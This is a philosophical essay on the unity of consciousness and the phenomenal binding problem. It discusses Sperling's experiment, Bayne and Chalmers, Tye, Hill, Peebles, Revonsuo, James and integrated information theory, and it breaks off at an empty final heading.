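Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, tested five people. The twelve-symbol cards had three rows of four, each with two letters and two numbers, and people saw each card for 50 milliseconds. When they had to write down everything, they got 4.3 symbols right on average. In other trials, a high, middle or low tone after the flash told them which row to write down. They could not know which row the tone would pick, so Sperling treated each row as a random sample and multiplied the score by three to estimate how many symbols were available. When the tone came immediately after the flash, the estimate was 9.1 of the twelve symbols, or about three per row. When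 it came a second later, people got only 38% of the row right, which corresponds to about 4.6 symbols across the card, only slightly more than when they had to write down everything.

Bayne and Chalmers quote slightly higher scores, 3.3 of four and 4.5 of twelve. The 3.3 matches the trials in which Sperling sounded the tone just before the flash, which gave 9.8 symbols across the card. Bayne and Chalmers also give a longer exposure, but Sperling varied the exposure from 15 to 500 milliseconds and found no systematic change in how many letters people could report.

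Just after the flash, a person can apparently report any one row but not two rows together, so access unity fails. Bayne and Chalmers suggest that the person might experience either a full set of sharp letters or a set of hazy patches. Either way, it is plausible that there is something it is like to see the whole display, and that this includes what it is like to see each part. They therefore see no reason to think phenomenal unity fails.

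They allow for other readings of the result, including that people have access to the whole display but lose it by reporting. Sperling's timings make this reading quite plausible, since most of the extra symbols were gone within a second. But the argument requires only that a system with a bottleneck be possible.

Bayne and Chalmers also leave open whether the person experiences the letters in detail. If so, the person experiences all the letters without having access to all of them at once. If the experience is hazy, the person has access to a letter's identity without experiencing that detail. They find the detailed version somewhat more plausible, but in both versions what the person can access differs from what the person experiences.

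An opponent could instead say that the person experiences each letter sharply but the whole display only as a haze, which would be a failure of phenomenal unity. Bayne and Chalmers consider this reading unmotivated and say they do not have to refute it. As long as the unified reading is coherent, nobody can infer a failure of phenomenal unity from a failure of access unity alone. They make the same reply to arguments from split-brain patients.

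The argument blocks that inference, but it does not show that the experience of Sperling's subjects was unified. The failure of access is also narrow. Two full rows contain eight symbols, well over the 4.3 that people could report, but one symbol from the top row and one from the bottom row fit easily within that limit. The experiment therefore shows a limit on how much a person can report together, but gives no reason to think that people lack access to the conjunction of two simple contents.

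### Local unity and global unity

In *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*, Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional binding, which integrates perceptual information and can happen without consciousness, from phenomenal binding, which integrates the qualities of experience. They also distinguish two levels of phenomenal unity. When someone consciously sees a red circle, the redness and the circularity have local unity within the object. The person's experience as a whole has global unity, whether or not its features belong to one object. For example, a sight and a sound can be parts of one experience even if the person does not attribute them to the same thing. They also conclude that local feature binding is not necessary for global unity, and that the mechanisms behind local binding may not be sufficient to explain global unity.

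The example of the sight and the sound shows that two particular experiences can be unified without being bound to one object. But the person in the example presumably binds plenty of other features, so the example does not show that a mind could have global unity if it never bound any features into objects. Bayne's appeal to visual agnosia in *Phenomenal Unity* comes closer to showing this. He says that people with this disorder may fail to bind features into objects but still experience the features together in a single conscious state. However, they may still bind features in hearing or touch.

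Lee-Youngzie and colleagues also expect functional and phenomenal binding to share some mechanisms, so their distinction is no reason for neuroscientists to ignore feature binding when they study unity. But it means that finding the mechanism for feature binding would not automatically explain global unity.

### Whether subsumption explains unity

Lee-Youngzie and colleagues agree with Bayne and Chalmers about the limits of feature binding but criticise their alternative. They argue that saying experiences occur within one encompassing state explains too little about the conditions and mechanisms that produce unity.

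The Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains why the account may be close to circular. On a permissive view of parts and wholes, any two things make up some larger thing. Mary's experience of the song and a protester's experience of sore feet would then be parts of a whole, but nobody experiences them together. Bayne therefore has to say that the whole must itself be an experience, and he then needs to explain when two experiences make up a further one. If they do so when they are phenomenally unified, the account has assumed what it was supposed to explain. Masrour, in *Unity, Mereology and Connectivity*, asks why we should think that experiences are unified because they are parts of a whole, rather than the other way round.

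Some critics also deny that unity requires a single experience that encompasses the others. According to the encyclopedia, Christopher Hill reports that he cannot find one by introspection, though Bayne denies that it is so hard to find. Masrour (2020), in *The Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness*, observes that mountains can form a range without forming another mountain. Experiences might likewise form a unified field that is not itself an experience.

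Bayne and Chalmers can answer part of the charge, because the unity thesis is not empty. It conflicts with a serious theory of consciousness, defended by David Rosenthal and others, on which a mental state is conscious if and only if the subject has a suitable thought about being in that state. A person could think "I am in A" and "I am in B" without thinking "I am in A and B". On this theory, A and B would then each be conscious but not unified, which the unity thesis rules out.

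But this defends the thesis that a subject's experiences are *always* unified, whereas the charge concerns the account of what unity *is*. Even the truth of the thesis may depend on what counts as a subject. Masrour argues that if a subject is a being with beliefs and desires, the thesis is probably false, because many theorists think that a split-brain patient is one such subject with two streams of consciousness. If a subject is just a perspective to which experiences appear, the thesis is true but has very little content. It would hold even if ten of Mary's experiences were completely separate from one another, because each would then have its own subject.

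Bayne and Chalmers say they do not know how to explain the unity thesis. They doubt that information integration could explain it, partly because it is unclear why integration would produce phenomenal unity and not just access unity. Their most developed suggestion is that the total experience is basic and individual experiences are aspects of it. If so, the song and the warmth of the wheel were never separate, and nothing has to join them. They call this suggestion highly speculative. It also would not explain which physical systems have a single total experience.

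So the charge is a fair criticism of subsumption as an explanation. But the argument that feature binding fails to explain global unity depends only on cases like the birdsong and the pain, so the charge does not affect it.

Lee-Youngzie and colleagues hope to give a more informative account with sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics that studies when local pieces of data fit together into a whole. In their example, a person sees a striped pattern on each side of a central point. Researchers would ask how similar the experience is from trial to trial while the person attends to the left half, the right half or the whole field. The two halves share a vertical line down the middle. If the measurements for each half imply the same thing about that line, the researchers can "glue" them into a single description of the whole field, then check that this description reproduces the original measurements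 for each half.

This condition is testable, but the proposal covers only a simplified visual field, and Lee-Youngzie and colleagues leave the experiments for future work. The proposal also explains least about the cases that made objectual unity look inadequate. In sheaf theory, two pieces with no overlap meet the gluing condition automatically, because they have no shared part on which they could differ. If birdsong and a pain share no part, the condition does not explain what unites them. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues suggest that simultaneity or shared content might organise experiences from different senses, but they have not worked this out. Their model also orders the parts of experience by subsumption, so it adds to that notion without replacing it.

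Another difficulty is that gluing tests whether contents are consistent, and Bayne and Chalmers distinguish consistency from phenomenal unity. The Penrose triangle, a drawing of an impossible object, looks coherent at each corner but has no consistent overall shape. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues use it as an example of local interpretations that cannot be glued together, yet people can see the whole drawing in one experience.

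Masrour instead builds global unity out of relations that people experience. He calls two experiences "bound" if an experience of some specific relation connects them, a much broader use of the word than in "feature binding". Mary might hear the song as coming from beside the wheel and see the wheel as nearer than the crossing. These relations form a chain from the song to the crossing, even if she experiences no direct relation between them. On Masrour's view, experiences are unified because chains like this connect them. If that is correct, binding in this broad sense explains more than the unity of single objects.

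The view implies that experiences cannot be unified without a chain. A possible counterexample is a mind that has only a visual experience of a red wall, a feeling of sadness and the thought that broccoli is healthy, all unified but otherwise unconnected. Masrour replies that we cannot yet tell whether such a mind is conceivable, because that depends on which account of unity is right. Some links in the chains may also be too weak to explain much. Mary's thought that it's a good day has no obvious place in the scene, so its only link to the song may be that she experiences the two as simultaneous. If that link is enough, it is hard to see how it differs from experiencing the two together, which the chain was supposed to explain.

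## The view that unified consciousness is integrated content

Bayne and Chalmers explain unity by a relation between experiences. Tye (2003), Hill (2014, 2018) and Peebles (2021) give a larger role to what the experiences represent. If Mary's sight of the crossing and her hearing of the song are unified because one content includes both, then whatever builds that content partly makes up the unity of her consciousness. Some computational binding problem would then be part of the problem of unity. The three accounts disagree about which binding problem this is and how much integration unity requires.

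### Four grades of integration

Suppose Mary feels that the wheel is warm (P) and hears that a song is playing (Q). The least demanding way to integrate these contents is bare conjunction, in which a single state represents P∧Q but no relation between the wheel and the song.

Placing the song and the wheel in one space adds a relation between them, for example that the song is coming from the right of the wheel. Conjoining their locations doesn't always supply that relation. If touch places the wheel straight ahead of Mary's chest and hearing places the song 40 degrees to the right of her nose, the conjunction leaves open which is further to the right. Settling that also requires information about which way her head is turned.

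Mutual consistency requires that P and Q could both be true, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjunction. A stick in water may look bent but feel straight, and Tye sees no reason why a single experience should not represent both. Conversely, what Mary hears is probably consistent with what a stranger in another city sees, but no state represents the two together.

In the most demanding grade, the whole changes its parts. A red book might look different beside a moving car from how it looks alone. Bayne and Chalmers call this gestalt unity and distinguish it from the unity that interests them. They say that if the car changes how the book looks, the total experience has to include the changed experience of the book, whether or not the person would have had that experience without the car. None of the three accounts below makes this grade a general condition of unity either.

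### Tye's single content

Tye holds that in ordinary perception there is only one experience, whereas philosophers usually ask how several experiences come to be unified. His example is a winetaster who sees red wine in a glass, smells it, tastes it, feels it on the tongue and flicks the glass to make it ring. On Tye's view, "an experience of a red shape" and "an experience of a fruity taste" are both true but incomplete descriptions of the same experience.

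He compares this with handwriting. Suppose Jones writes both illegibly and painstakingly. If he does one with each hand, there are two acts of writing. If he does both with the same hand, there is one act with two features, and nobody would look for a third act joining an illegible one to a painstaking one. Similarly, a sudden desire for a beer with a ham sandwich is one desire, not three.

The qualities that a person experiences are therefore what needs unifying, and they are unified when they enter into the same content. Bayne, in *Divided brains and unified phenomenology*, identifies this as the new part of the account, since most other accounts describe unity as a relation between experiences. Tye derives a logical criterion for unity from it, in which E(P) means "the person has an experience of P". If a loud sound and a bright flash are unified, E(sound) and E(flash) together entail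 E(sound∧flash). The entailment fails if they are not unified, because the person then has two experiences with separate contents.

On Tye's account, simply conjoining contents is enough to unify them. The winetaster sees the wine in the glass and tastes it in the mouth, so the qualities don't have to belong to one object in one place, and Tye's remarks about the stick show that they don't have to be consistent. The relevant binding problem is therefore how a system brings separately processed contents into one representation. Feature binding matters less directly, because a system that can't bind features will get some contents wrong, but a list of unbound features could still be a single content.

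The experience of a red square beside a green triangle raises a difficulty for Tye. Anyone who can have it can also experience a green square beside a red triangle, and the obvious explanation is that both experiences are built from reusable parts. One part represents a red square, and that content is available to influence belief, which is roughly what Tye's theory requires of an experience. This suggests that the part is itself an experience. Tye replies that only the largest such state counts, just as a lump of clay that would be a statue on its own isn't one when it is buried seamlessly in a cube of clay.

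Bayne objects in *Phenomenal Unity* that experiences are events, and events often contain smaller events of the same kind, as battles contain smaller battles. Tye also counts everything between waking and dreamless sleep as one experience. If someone has a headache in the morning and another at night, Tye has to speak of two "stages" of that experience, and Bayne thinks these stages are just experiences under another name. Bayne's objection seems right about how to count experiences, but it doesn't refute the claim about content, because someone who counts many experiences can still hold that they are unified when their contents form one content.

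### Peebles's sparse phenomenology

Peebles accepts that binding can change what an experience is like by adding content. Binding redness and squareness to one object does this, and so does seeing a laptop and a desk in one space.

Peebles finds no experience of unity beyond object unity and spatial unity in perception (and in perceptual memory and imagination, taken by themselves). When Peebles looks at the corner of an office and thinks about putting a lamp there, there is a sight and a thought, but their occurring together adds nothing to the experience. The two are unified by access, meaning that both contents are available to the same system, at the same point in its processing, for use in speech, thought and action.

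On this account, feature binding and spatial integration explain everything about how unity feels, so computational binding has a larger role than it does for Tye. For the rest of unity, Peebles requires less than bare conjunction. Sperling's experiment seems to rule out an access account, because people could report any one row of letters but not all of them together. Peebles replies that having two abilities is different from being able to use both at once. Someone sitting between a door and a window that are too far apart to reach together still has the ability to open each. In the same way, a person can have access to each row even though reporting one prevents reporting another.

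If this reply is right, contents can be unified without being representationally unified. The machine that reads two logs one at a time, without remembering one while reading the other, might be an example. That depends on what makes two contents available at the same point, and the analogy with the door and the window is less helpful here. If one person can open only the door and another only the window, both abilities are present in the room, but nobody has both. We can distinguish this from a case where one person has both abilities because we already know how to count people. An account of unity has to explain what makes two contents available to one system without presupposing an answer, and "the same functional point" so far only names that condition without explaining it.

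A thought experiment by the philosopher Barry Dainton tests the other half of the account. Someone's detached head flies through the sky strapped to a toy plane while the body walks deep in the ocean. The person sees and hears from the head and feels from the body. Dainton thinks these experiences would be unified even though the person perceives no particular spatial relation between the sky and the sea. Peebles agrees that they would be unified, by access, but denies that the person would experience their unity, just as with the office corner and the lamp.

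Many philosophers will find that hard to accept, and Peebles admits that the two sides have reached something of an impasse. Masrour classes anyone who denies that unity makes a difference to experience as a sceptic about phenomenal unity, and rejects such scepticism because it conflicts with introspection backed by reflection. But Peebles also relies on introspection to conclude that unity makes no difference to experience.

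### Hill's several relations

Hill's *Unity of consciousness* (2018) separates the question of how far unity extends among a person's simultaneous experiences from whether it is fundamental or consists in something more basic. On the second question, he holds that unity consists in several things. In their report on a 2011 conference, *How Should We Model the Unity of Consciousness?*, Connolly, French and colleagues write that Hill and David Bennett reduce phenomenal unity "without residue" to relations such as object unity and spatial unity. If so, explaining how we experience redness and squareness as belonging to one object would fully explain their unity. For the song and the wheel, we would have to explain a different relation.

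The integration required therefore varies from pair to pair. A colour and a shape might have to belong to one object, while a sound and a sight might only have to share a space. Hill also includes attentional unity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as competition for attention. Mary's listening to the song can take attention away from the crossing even if she represents no connection between them.

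If several different relations can unify experiences, unity need not be transitive. In Hurley's example of partial unity, an experience of red is unified with an experience of heat and with a feeling of dizziness, but the heat and the dizziness are not unified with each other. Hill accepts that unity can be partial. On his account, this could happen if one relation held between red and heat, another held between red and dizziness, and none held between heat and dizziness.

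The account has to explain why these relations count as forms of unity and others do not. Mary's experience of the song may closely resemble a protester's experience of it, but resemblance doesn't unify the two. Masrour describes Hill's phenomenal unity as a disjunctive property, meaning that experiences have it if they stand in any one of several relations, though the relations share no common basis. If so, it is hard to see how to decide whether a newly proposed relation belongs on the list. The encyclopedia attributes to Hill the somewhat different idea that spatial and attentional unity are specific forms of phenomenal unity, as scarlet and crimson are specific forms of red. That would answer the question, but the theory would then have to explain what the relations have in common.

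### The regress of conjunctions

Tye's account depends on the claim that if someone represents P∧Q, then P and Q are unified for them. Suppose one of Mary's states represents P and another represents Q, and we try to unify them by adding a third state that represents P∧Q. If the first two states needed something to unify them, so do all three. Adding a fourth state that represents P, Q and P∧Q together leaves four states to unify, and so on.

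The regress stops if we look only at the contents. Three contents P, Q and R have three conjunctions of two and one conjunction of all three, which makes seven contents. Conjoining any of these produces nothing new, since (P∧Q)∧(Q∧R) is equivalent to P∧Q∧R. But this doesn't unify the states that carry the contents. If each of the seven were written on a separate slip of paper, having P∧Q∧R on one slip wouldn't attach that slip to the others.

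The machine with two logs is a simple example of the problem. When it follows its rule and writes "P and Q", it adds another entry to its store, but the original entries are no more integrated than before.

Tye avoids the regress by denying that there are separate states to unify. If Mary has one state with the content P∧Q, then "she experiences P" is a less complete description of that same state. Peebles avoids it by arguing that there is nothing more to P∧Q being available than P and Q both being available, just as someone who is both a lawyer and an accountant is not also a third thing, a lawyer-and-accountant. Tye also raises a regress against subsumption, and Bayne replies that everything is a part of itself, which stops the series at the total experience.

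So the regress defeats the view that an extra conjunctive state unifies separate states, but not the view that there is only one state. Tye's reply raises the question of unity again, though, because we now need to know when a person has one state with the content P∧Q and when they have two states, one with the content P and the other with the content Q. We can't answer this by pointing out that the contents have a conjunction, since the contents of what Mary sees and what a stranger sees have one too.

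Tye holds that events in the visual cortex, the auditory cortex and elsewhere jointly constitute one experience. If all of a winetaster's senses except sight were blocked, the visual events would constitute an experience by themselves, just as a small part of a clay statue would constitute a pot if an artist removed the rest. This explains how a single experience can have a scattered physical basis, but not why the events constitute one experience rather than five.

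Tye's reply to another objection suggests an answer. A critic asks why people form separate beliefs about how things look and how they sound if they have only one experience. Tye replies that they don't have to, since we can know that something looks red and is making a loud noise as directly as we can know that it looks red and round. Direct knowledge of such a conjunction is almost exactly the working test for representational unity. A follower of Tye could then say that a person has one experience when the conjunction of two contents is directly available, and two when each content is available but the conjunction is not. The account would no longer be circular, but whether a person's consciousness is unified would depend on how their mind gives access to contents.

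A similar distinction separates two remarks that Connolly and colleagues report from the conference, both explaining unity by "mere conjunction". Alex Byrne suggested that the unity of a sunset and a pain consists only in experiencing them at the same time. David Chalmers said that the best representationalist view puts the conjunction in the content, so that someone who hears a voice and sees a cup represents one world that includes both. Byrne's suggestion amounts to E(P)∧E(Q), and Chalmers's to E(P∧Q).

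Connolly and colleagues object to conjunctive views with a case from Elizabeth Schechter, in which one subject experiences a mug on the left and a pencil on the right, but there is nothing it is like for the subject to experience the two together. If the case is coherent, it refutes Byrne's suggestion, because the subject has both experiences at once. It doesn't refute the version Chalmers described, because a defender can say the subject has no experience with the conjunctive content.

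### Whether the unity thesis rules these theories out

Bayne and Chalmers use the dependence on access to argue against many representationalist theories. These theories, including Tye's and Fred Dretske's, hold that a mental state is phenomenally conscious if and only if it represents something and plays a suitable functional role, usually one that involves access and control.

Suppose one state represents red on the left, another represents green on the right, and both play the role. On such a theory, the two are unified only if a state whose content entails both of theirs also plays the role. But in a system with a bottleneck, each state could play the role while no state with the combined content did. The system would then have two conscious states that were not unified. The unity thesis says this is impossible for any subject, so the theory and the thesis can't both be true.

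The same argument applies to higher-order theories, such as Rosenthal's, on which a state is conscious when the subject has a thought about it. Having a thought about each of two states doesn't guarantee having a thought about both together. Bayne and Chalmers add that this joint thought would probably often be missing, since a person with a hundred conscious states is unlikely to have a single thought about all of them. They extend the argument to theories that replace the higher-order thought with a higher-order perception.

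A defender of either theory can reject the unity thesis or limit it to normal human beings. Bayne and Chalmers regard this as a real option, though it means giving up a strong intuition. Bayne's *The Quilt of Consciousness* raises a stronger objection, that any adequate theory of consciousness must be consistent with unity. A defender could also add a clause saying that any conjunction of conscious states counts as conscious, but that would make unity true by stipulation. A representationalist could instead drop the appeal to functional role and say that conscious states represent their contents in a special phenomenal way. This might save the unity thesis, but it gives up the hope of explaining consciousness in other terms.

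Representationalists can also reply by appealing to Peebles's distinction between having abilities and using them together. If two contents can be unified even when the subject cannot use their conjunction, a bottleneck does not produce disunity. But representationalists must then accept the weaker notion of unity described above.

In *On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis*, Duindam (2019) defends higher-order theories by pointing out that higher-order thoughts are usually unconscious. Someone who consciously thinks "I am in A" and "I am in B" might also have the unconscious thought "I am in A and B". Duindam adds that Rosenthal allows a higher-order thought to cover an undifferentiated bunch of states "wholesale", so the conjunctive thought would not need to be detailed.

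This shows that a higher-order theorist can accept the unity thesis, but it doesn't explain why the conjunctive thought must always be there, as the thesis requires. The wholesale version has a further problem. Bayne and Chalmers assume that on these theories the content of the higher-order thought determines what an experience is like. A thought about an undifferentiated bunch would then leave out what it is like to be in A in particular, so it could not provide an experience that includes A.

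Duindam also argues that there was never a conflict. Duindam thinks the only principled way to count subjects is to count unified streams of consciousness. That makes the unity thesis trivial, much as Masrour's thin notion of a subject does, and a trivial thesis can't refute any theory of consciousness. The substantive question is whether human beings ever have disunified experiences, and a representationalist or higher-order theorist can accept whatever answer the evidence supports.

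Most of these replies give up the claim that unity is guaranteed, on which the argument mostly depends. Bayne and Chalmers themselves say that a higher-order theory has a natural account of unity, on which two states are unified when a person thinks about them jointly. They object that nothing ensures that this joint thought occurs. A philosopher who identifies unity with integrated content can likewise accept that unity is not guaranteed, and say that a person's consciousness is unified only as far as its contents are integrated.

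## The view that phenomenal binding is a further problem

The accounts of Tye, Hill and Peebles leave little to explain about the unity of the song and the crossing once we know how Mary's brain integrates them or gives her access to both. Other writers think we would still have to answer the main question, which is why Mary has one experience of both instead of two separate experiences at the same time. They regard phenomenal binding as a separate problem that could remain even after someone solved every computational binding problem.

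### Smythies's two problems

In 1994 the neuroscientist John Smythies distinguished two binding problems, which he labelled BP1 and BP2. BP1 is the problem of how neural networks represent a single object in the world rather than a loose collection of shapes, colours and movements. Solving it requires a mechanism that puts the right colour in the right shape and keeps the two together as the object moves, and Smythies saw no particular difficulty there. BP2 is the problem of how the brain constructs the object as we experience it, which he called "another matter altogether".

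In 1999, Revonsuo distinguished stimulus-related binding from consciousness-related binding, and knew of no other author who had clearly separated the two. Stimulus-related binding is any neural processing that represents the unity of a stimulus, whether or not the processing is conscious. Consciousness-related binding is the brain's construction of a unified percept in experience, even though the mechanisms needed for colour, movement, sound and touch are spread across the cortex.

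Revonsuo argues that each kind of binding can occur without the other. In anaesthetised animals, neurons synchronise in response to a real object. Revonsuo takes the animals to be completely unconscious, so the synchrony can't reflect any unity in their experience. Dreams show the opposite, since a dreamer sees unified objects and people that aren't there. So do random-dot stereograms, which look like scattered black dots until the viewer fuses the two eyes' images and sees a solid three-dimensional shape.

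The argument from anaesthesia depends on which drug the experimenters used. According to *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, people can dream under ketamine, and their brains then show widespread and varied patterns of causal interaction, as they do in wakefulness. Under other anaesthetics, the brain's responses are local, brief and stereotyped. Synchrony recorded under one of these other drugs is therefore better evidence for Revonsuo's claim than synchrony recorded under ketamine.

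The dreams and stereograms show that experience can be unified when the stimulus is not, but not that it can be unified without computational binding. For someone to see the hidden shape in a stereogram, the visual system has to match dots between the two eyes' images and work out their depth from small differences in position. A dreaming brain presumably has to keep track of which colour goes with which dream object. Revonsuo's distinction therefore separates experience from the outside world more clearly than from information processing.

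### Brain activity before and after a hidden shape appears

Revonsuo and three colleagues used the same kind of picture to look for the neural basis of a unified percept. They recorded electrical activity from eight people, using 20 scalp electrodes, and measured its power between 36 and 44 Hz, a range centered on the 40-Hz rhythm that many researchers had linked to binding.

In one part of the study, people viewed the same picture steadily, seeing it as a jumble of dots in one condition and as a symmetrical three-dimensional shape in another. The two views look very different, but 40-Hz power did not differ significantly between them. In the other part, people began with the jumble and pressed a button as soon as they saw the shape clearly. Between 500 and 300 milliseconds before the button press, 40-Hz power rose at the back of the head and on the right side, compared with a control picture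 that contained no shape.

Revonsuo concludes that 40-Hz synchrony helps to construct the unified percept but does not sustain it. Seeing the dots must differ neurally from seeing the shape, but during steady viewing the difference was apparently not in 40-Hz synchrony. Revonsuo's conclusion fits the proposal by Engel, Singer and colleagues that synchrony is a precondition for information to enter consciousness.

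The timing is less clear than this suggests, because pressing a button takes time. If people pressed it 400 milliseconds after the shape appeared to them, the rise in power lasted from 100 milliseconds before the shape appeared until 100 milliseconds after. Some of the activity could then belong to the experience itself, or to recognising that there was something to report. The lack of a difference during steady viewing is also weak evidence. Only eight people took part, and scalp electrodes detect only the summed activity of very large groups of neurons, so they could have missed synchrony that continued within a small group.

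A more basic limit is that the study compared two unified experiences. People who saw only a jumble still saw all the dots together in one visual field. The experiences differed in whether the dots formed an object, so the study concerns local unity. It could not have identified what makes a person experience the left and right sides of a jumble together.

### James's sentence and the combination of subjects

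William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), imagines telling each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close together the men stand, and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody will be conscious of the whole sentence. James was arguing against the theory that a mind consists of many smaller pieces of mind.

Panpsychists face this argument most directly. Its modern form is the subject-summing argument, according to which the existence of several subjects never guarantees the existence of a further subject made up of them. Some panpsychists answer that a special relation, "phenomenal bonding", joins small subjects into a larger one. S. Siddharth objects that this answer begs the question unless we can form a positive conception of the relation that goes beyond its role, and that we cannot. Calling it "whatever makes subjects combine" would only restate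 the problem. *A Reply to S Siddharth's 'Against Phenomenal Bonding'* rejects both claims as unjustified or false. The dispute resembles the one about subsumption, where critics also complained that the relation had no description independent of the unity it was supposed to explain.

James's problem can also arise for theories that are not panpsychist. If one area of the cortex produced an experience of colour and another produced an experience of movement, we would have to ask how the two experiences become one, much as with the men and their words. Someone who holds that no experience occurs until the brain has combined the information avoids this version of the problem, but still has to say which kind of combination produces an experience.

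James's example of the twelve men doesn't settle whether combining information is enough for joint experience, because the men never exchange any. Suppose the first man writes the number of letters in his word on a slip of paper and passes it on, each of the others adds the number of letters in his own word, and the twelfth announces the total. The total depends on all twelve words, although no man knows more than one word and a number. Nobody in the row is conscious of the sentence, and few people would say that the row itself is. So a system can combine information from many parts without plausibly having a joint experience. But the row combines very little information. It can't repeat the sentence, say what it means or draw conclusions from it, and a functionalist could reasonably say that joint experience requires those abilities.

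### Sorting features and experiencing them together

The philosopher Eric LaRock makes a similar argument about synchrony and attention, two of the mechanisms that neuroscientists have most often proposed. He argues that they may sort features into the right groups without explaining why anyone has a unified experience of those features.

The four-unit network illustrates his point. When it binds by timing, the pattern of firing indicates which colour goes with which shape. Four lamps blinking in the same pattern would give an observer the same information, but we don't suppose that lamps that light up together share an experience. Similarly, attention may pick out the right pair of features, but that does not rule out separate, simultaneous experiences of red and square.

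LaRock's argument about synchrony and attention would apply equally to conjunction units, enhanced firing rates or any other mechanism that we describe only by what it does. It therefore gives neuroscientists no reason to replace these mechanisms with others of the same type. If it succeeds, it shows that an explanation of unified experience also needs a principle connecting some kind of process with experience.

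### Two arguments against a general identity

Chris Percy and Andrés Gómez-Emilsson consider what such a principle could be in *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem* (2025). They define the phenomenal binding problem as identifying the mechanism that turns small units of information into a single complex experience. For example, people experience the "pixels" of a visual scene as one image, but a brain might have processed the scene just as well with a separate experience for each pixel. They distinguish explaining why a function comes with one complex experience rather than many simple ones from the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain why any function comes with experience at all.

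On this view, phenomenal binding needs explaining even if consciousness is not unified across everything a person experiences. If someone has ever seen two words at once, something must explain why both were in one experience. A philosopher who thinks that consciousness is usually fragmented, or that attention unifies it only occasionally, must still explain the occasions when it is unified.

Percy and Gómez-Emilsson give two reasons against the simplest account of phenomenal binding, which is that it is just information processing that combines information. They argue that this account can't be right without further restrictions.

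Information processing takes place at many levels at once. While Mary listens to a song, a scientist could describe the activity in her head as interactions between particles, molecules, neurons, groups of neurons or whole brain modules. Each description gives a different diagram of what causes what, and at each level some processing combines information. But Mary has one experience at that moment, not one for each level. Information processing in general therefore can't correspond one-to-one with her experience.

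The other reason is that the brain processes a great deal of information without the person being aware of it, and this processing continually affects what they are aware of. If every causal connection that carried information also joined experiences, Mary's experience would include all this unconscious processing. Her skull would not set a limit either, since information passes through that too.

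Both arguments seem sound, but they rule out only the claim that processing that combines information always binds experiences too. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson accept that a specific type of processing might do so, which would make phenomenal binding a type of computational binding. Given their arguments, a theory should specify the level at which experiences occur and where one experience ends. The philosopher James Garson thinks the whole problem rests on a confusion.

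### Neural networks

Percy and Agarwal (2026) raise the problem for networks in particular in *The phenomenal binding problem for neural networks*. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, cites them to support the claim that a network's ability to combine information does not explain phenomenal binding.

The four-unit network with its extra unit for red squares shows why one might think phenomenal binding is a further problem. The extra unit carries the conjunction, but its activity is a single number, 1 or 0. That number doesn't contain red and square as two elements of the rich content of an experience. They are present as two elements only in the activity of the separate red and square units, and then we still have to explain what joins them. Adding more units, or units that respond to more complicated patterns, gives the same choice between one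 number and many separate ones.

A functionalist will say that the extra unit's 1 means "red square" because of what switches the unit on and how the rest of the network responds, so nobody should expect to find that meaning in the number itself. This seems a good answer for content, but the two sides disagree about whether it is also an answer for experience.

Hoel describes it as known that combining information does not explain phenomenal binding. The arguments of Percy and Gómez-Emilsson do not support a claim this strong, unless it means only that combining information *as such* does not explain it. Hoel is interested in designing AI systems that as few theories of consciousness as possible could count as conscious. Citing an unpublished manuscript, Hoel suggests that feedforward networks, in which signals travel in one direction only, may have difficulty supporting phenomenal binding.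 Hoel leaves it as a goal for research to prove that no feedforward network could meet the minimal conditions.

### Answers that look for one physical thing

Field theories of consciousness start from the idea that if a collection of separate units can't explain a unified experience, something in the brain that isn't a collection might. Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues (2025), in *The "Actor Framework" for artificial consciousness*, review 21 theories that locate consciousness in a physical field, such as the brain's electromagnetic field. A field extends through space and, on some interpretations of physics, is a single object, so they regard it as a natural physical counterpart of a unified experience. They also say that no experiment has directly tested any of the proposed mechanisms.

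Like information processing, the brain's electromagnetic field extends through parts of the brain that work unconsciously, and it also extends beyond the head. Field theorists therefore need something to divide it, and Percy and colleagues suggest that the field's topology, roughly the way its regions connect, could provide real boundaries. But if those boundaries determine which contents go together, the fact that the whole field is one object explains much less.

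*How Quantum is Life?* draws a more radical conclusion from the fact that we can hold several words in mind at once. It considers two explanations. The first is that the physical activity behind the words might occur in sequence, with the words simultaneous only in experience. The essay objects that in classical physics what happens next depends only on the present state, which does not include the earlier steps. The second is that the activity might occur in different places at the same time. But classical influences take time to travel, so nothing connects the places at that instant. The essay concludes that classical physics fails in both cases and that quantum physics offers some options for the second.

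Neither objection is decisive. A present state can contain traces of earlier ones, as a page contains words written one after another. Signals in the brain can pass between areas many times within a few tenths of a second. The second objection succeeds only if an experience of simultaneous contents requires a physical connection at a single instant, and a functionalist has no reason to accept that. An experience *of* things as simultaneous might depend on a process that takes time, just as an experience of red does not require red neurons.

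### Integrated information theory's answer

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) gives a more exact account of what makes many units one thing. According to its axiom of integration, every experience is unified and does not reduce to separate parts. The contents of an experience can still seem unconnected, as when someone sees a chair while listening to unrelated music, but to experience the two as unrelated, they must experience both.

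The next question in IIT is what a physical system would have to be like to have this property. Its measure of integration, φ, indicates how much a system's causal power over itself depends on the system being whole. To find φ, a theorist considers the ways to cut the system into parts, including cuts that block signals in only one direction, and finds the cut that makes the least difference to that power. If some cut makes no difference, φ is zero.

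Suppose two units, A and B, each copy the other's last value at every step. Blocking the signals in either direction changes what the pair does, so φ is above zero. If A and B each keep their own value instead, cutting all the connections between them changes nothing, and φ is zero. It is also zero if B copies A but A takes its value from outside the pair, because blocking signals from B to A makes no difference. For the same reason, every purely feedforward network has a φ of zero.

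A *complex* is a set of units with a higher φ than any other overlapping set. IIT identifies each complex with a subject of experience, and its internal causal structure with what that subject experiences. As Percy and Gómez-Emilsson interpret the theory, the parts of a complex do not exist as separate entities while the complex lasts, so there are no small experiences to combine and James's problem does not arise.

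The definition also meets the two demands that Percy and Gómez-Emilsson make of a theory of phenomenal binding. A theorist can calculate φ for neurons, for groups of neurons or at other scales, and the highest value determines the level. The same rule determines the boundary. Neurons outside the complex can affect Mary's experience without being part of it, as when unconscious processing affects what she hears.

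### One computation with and without unity

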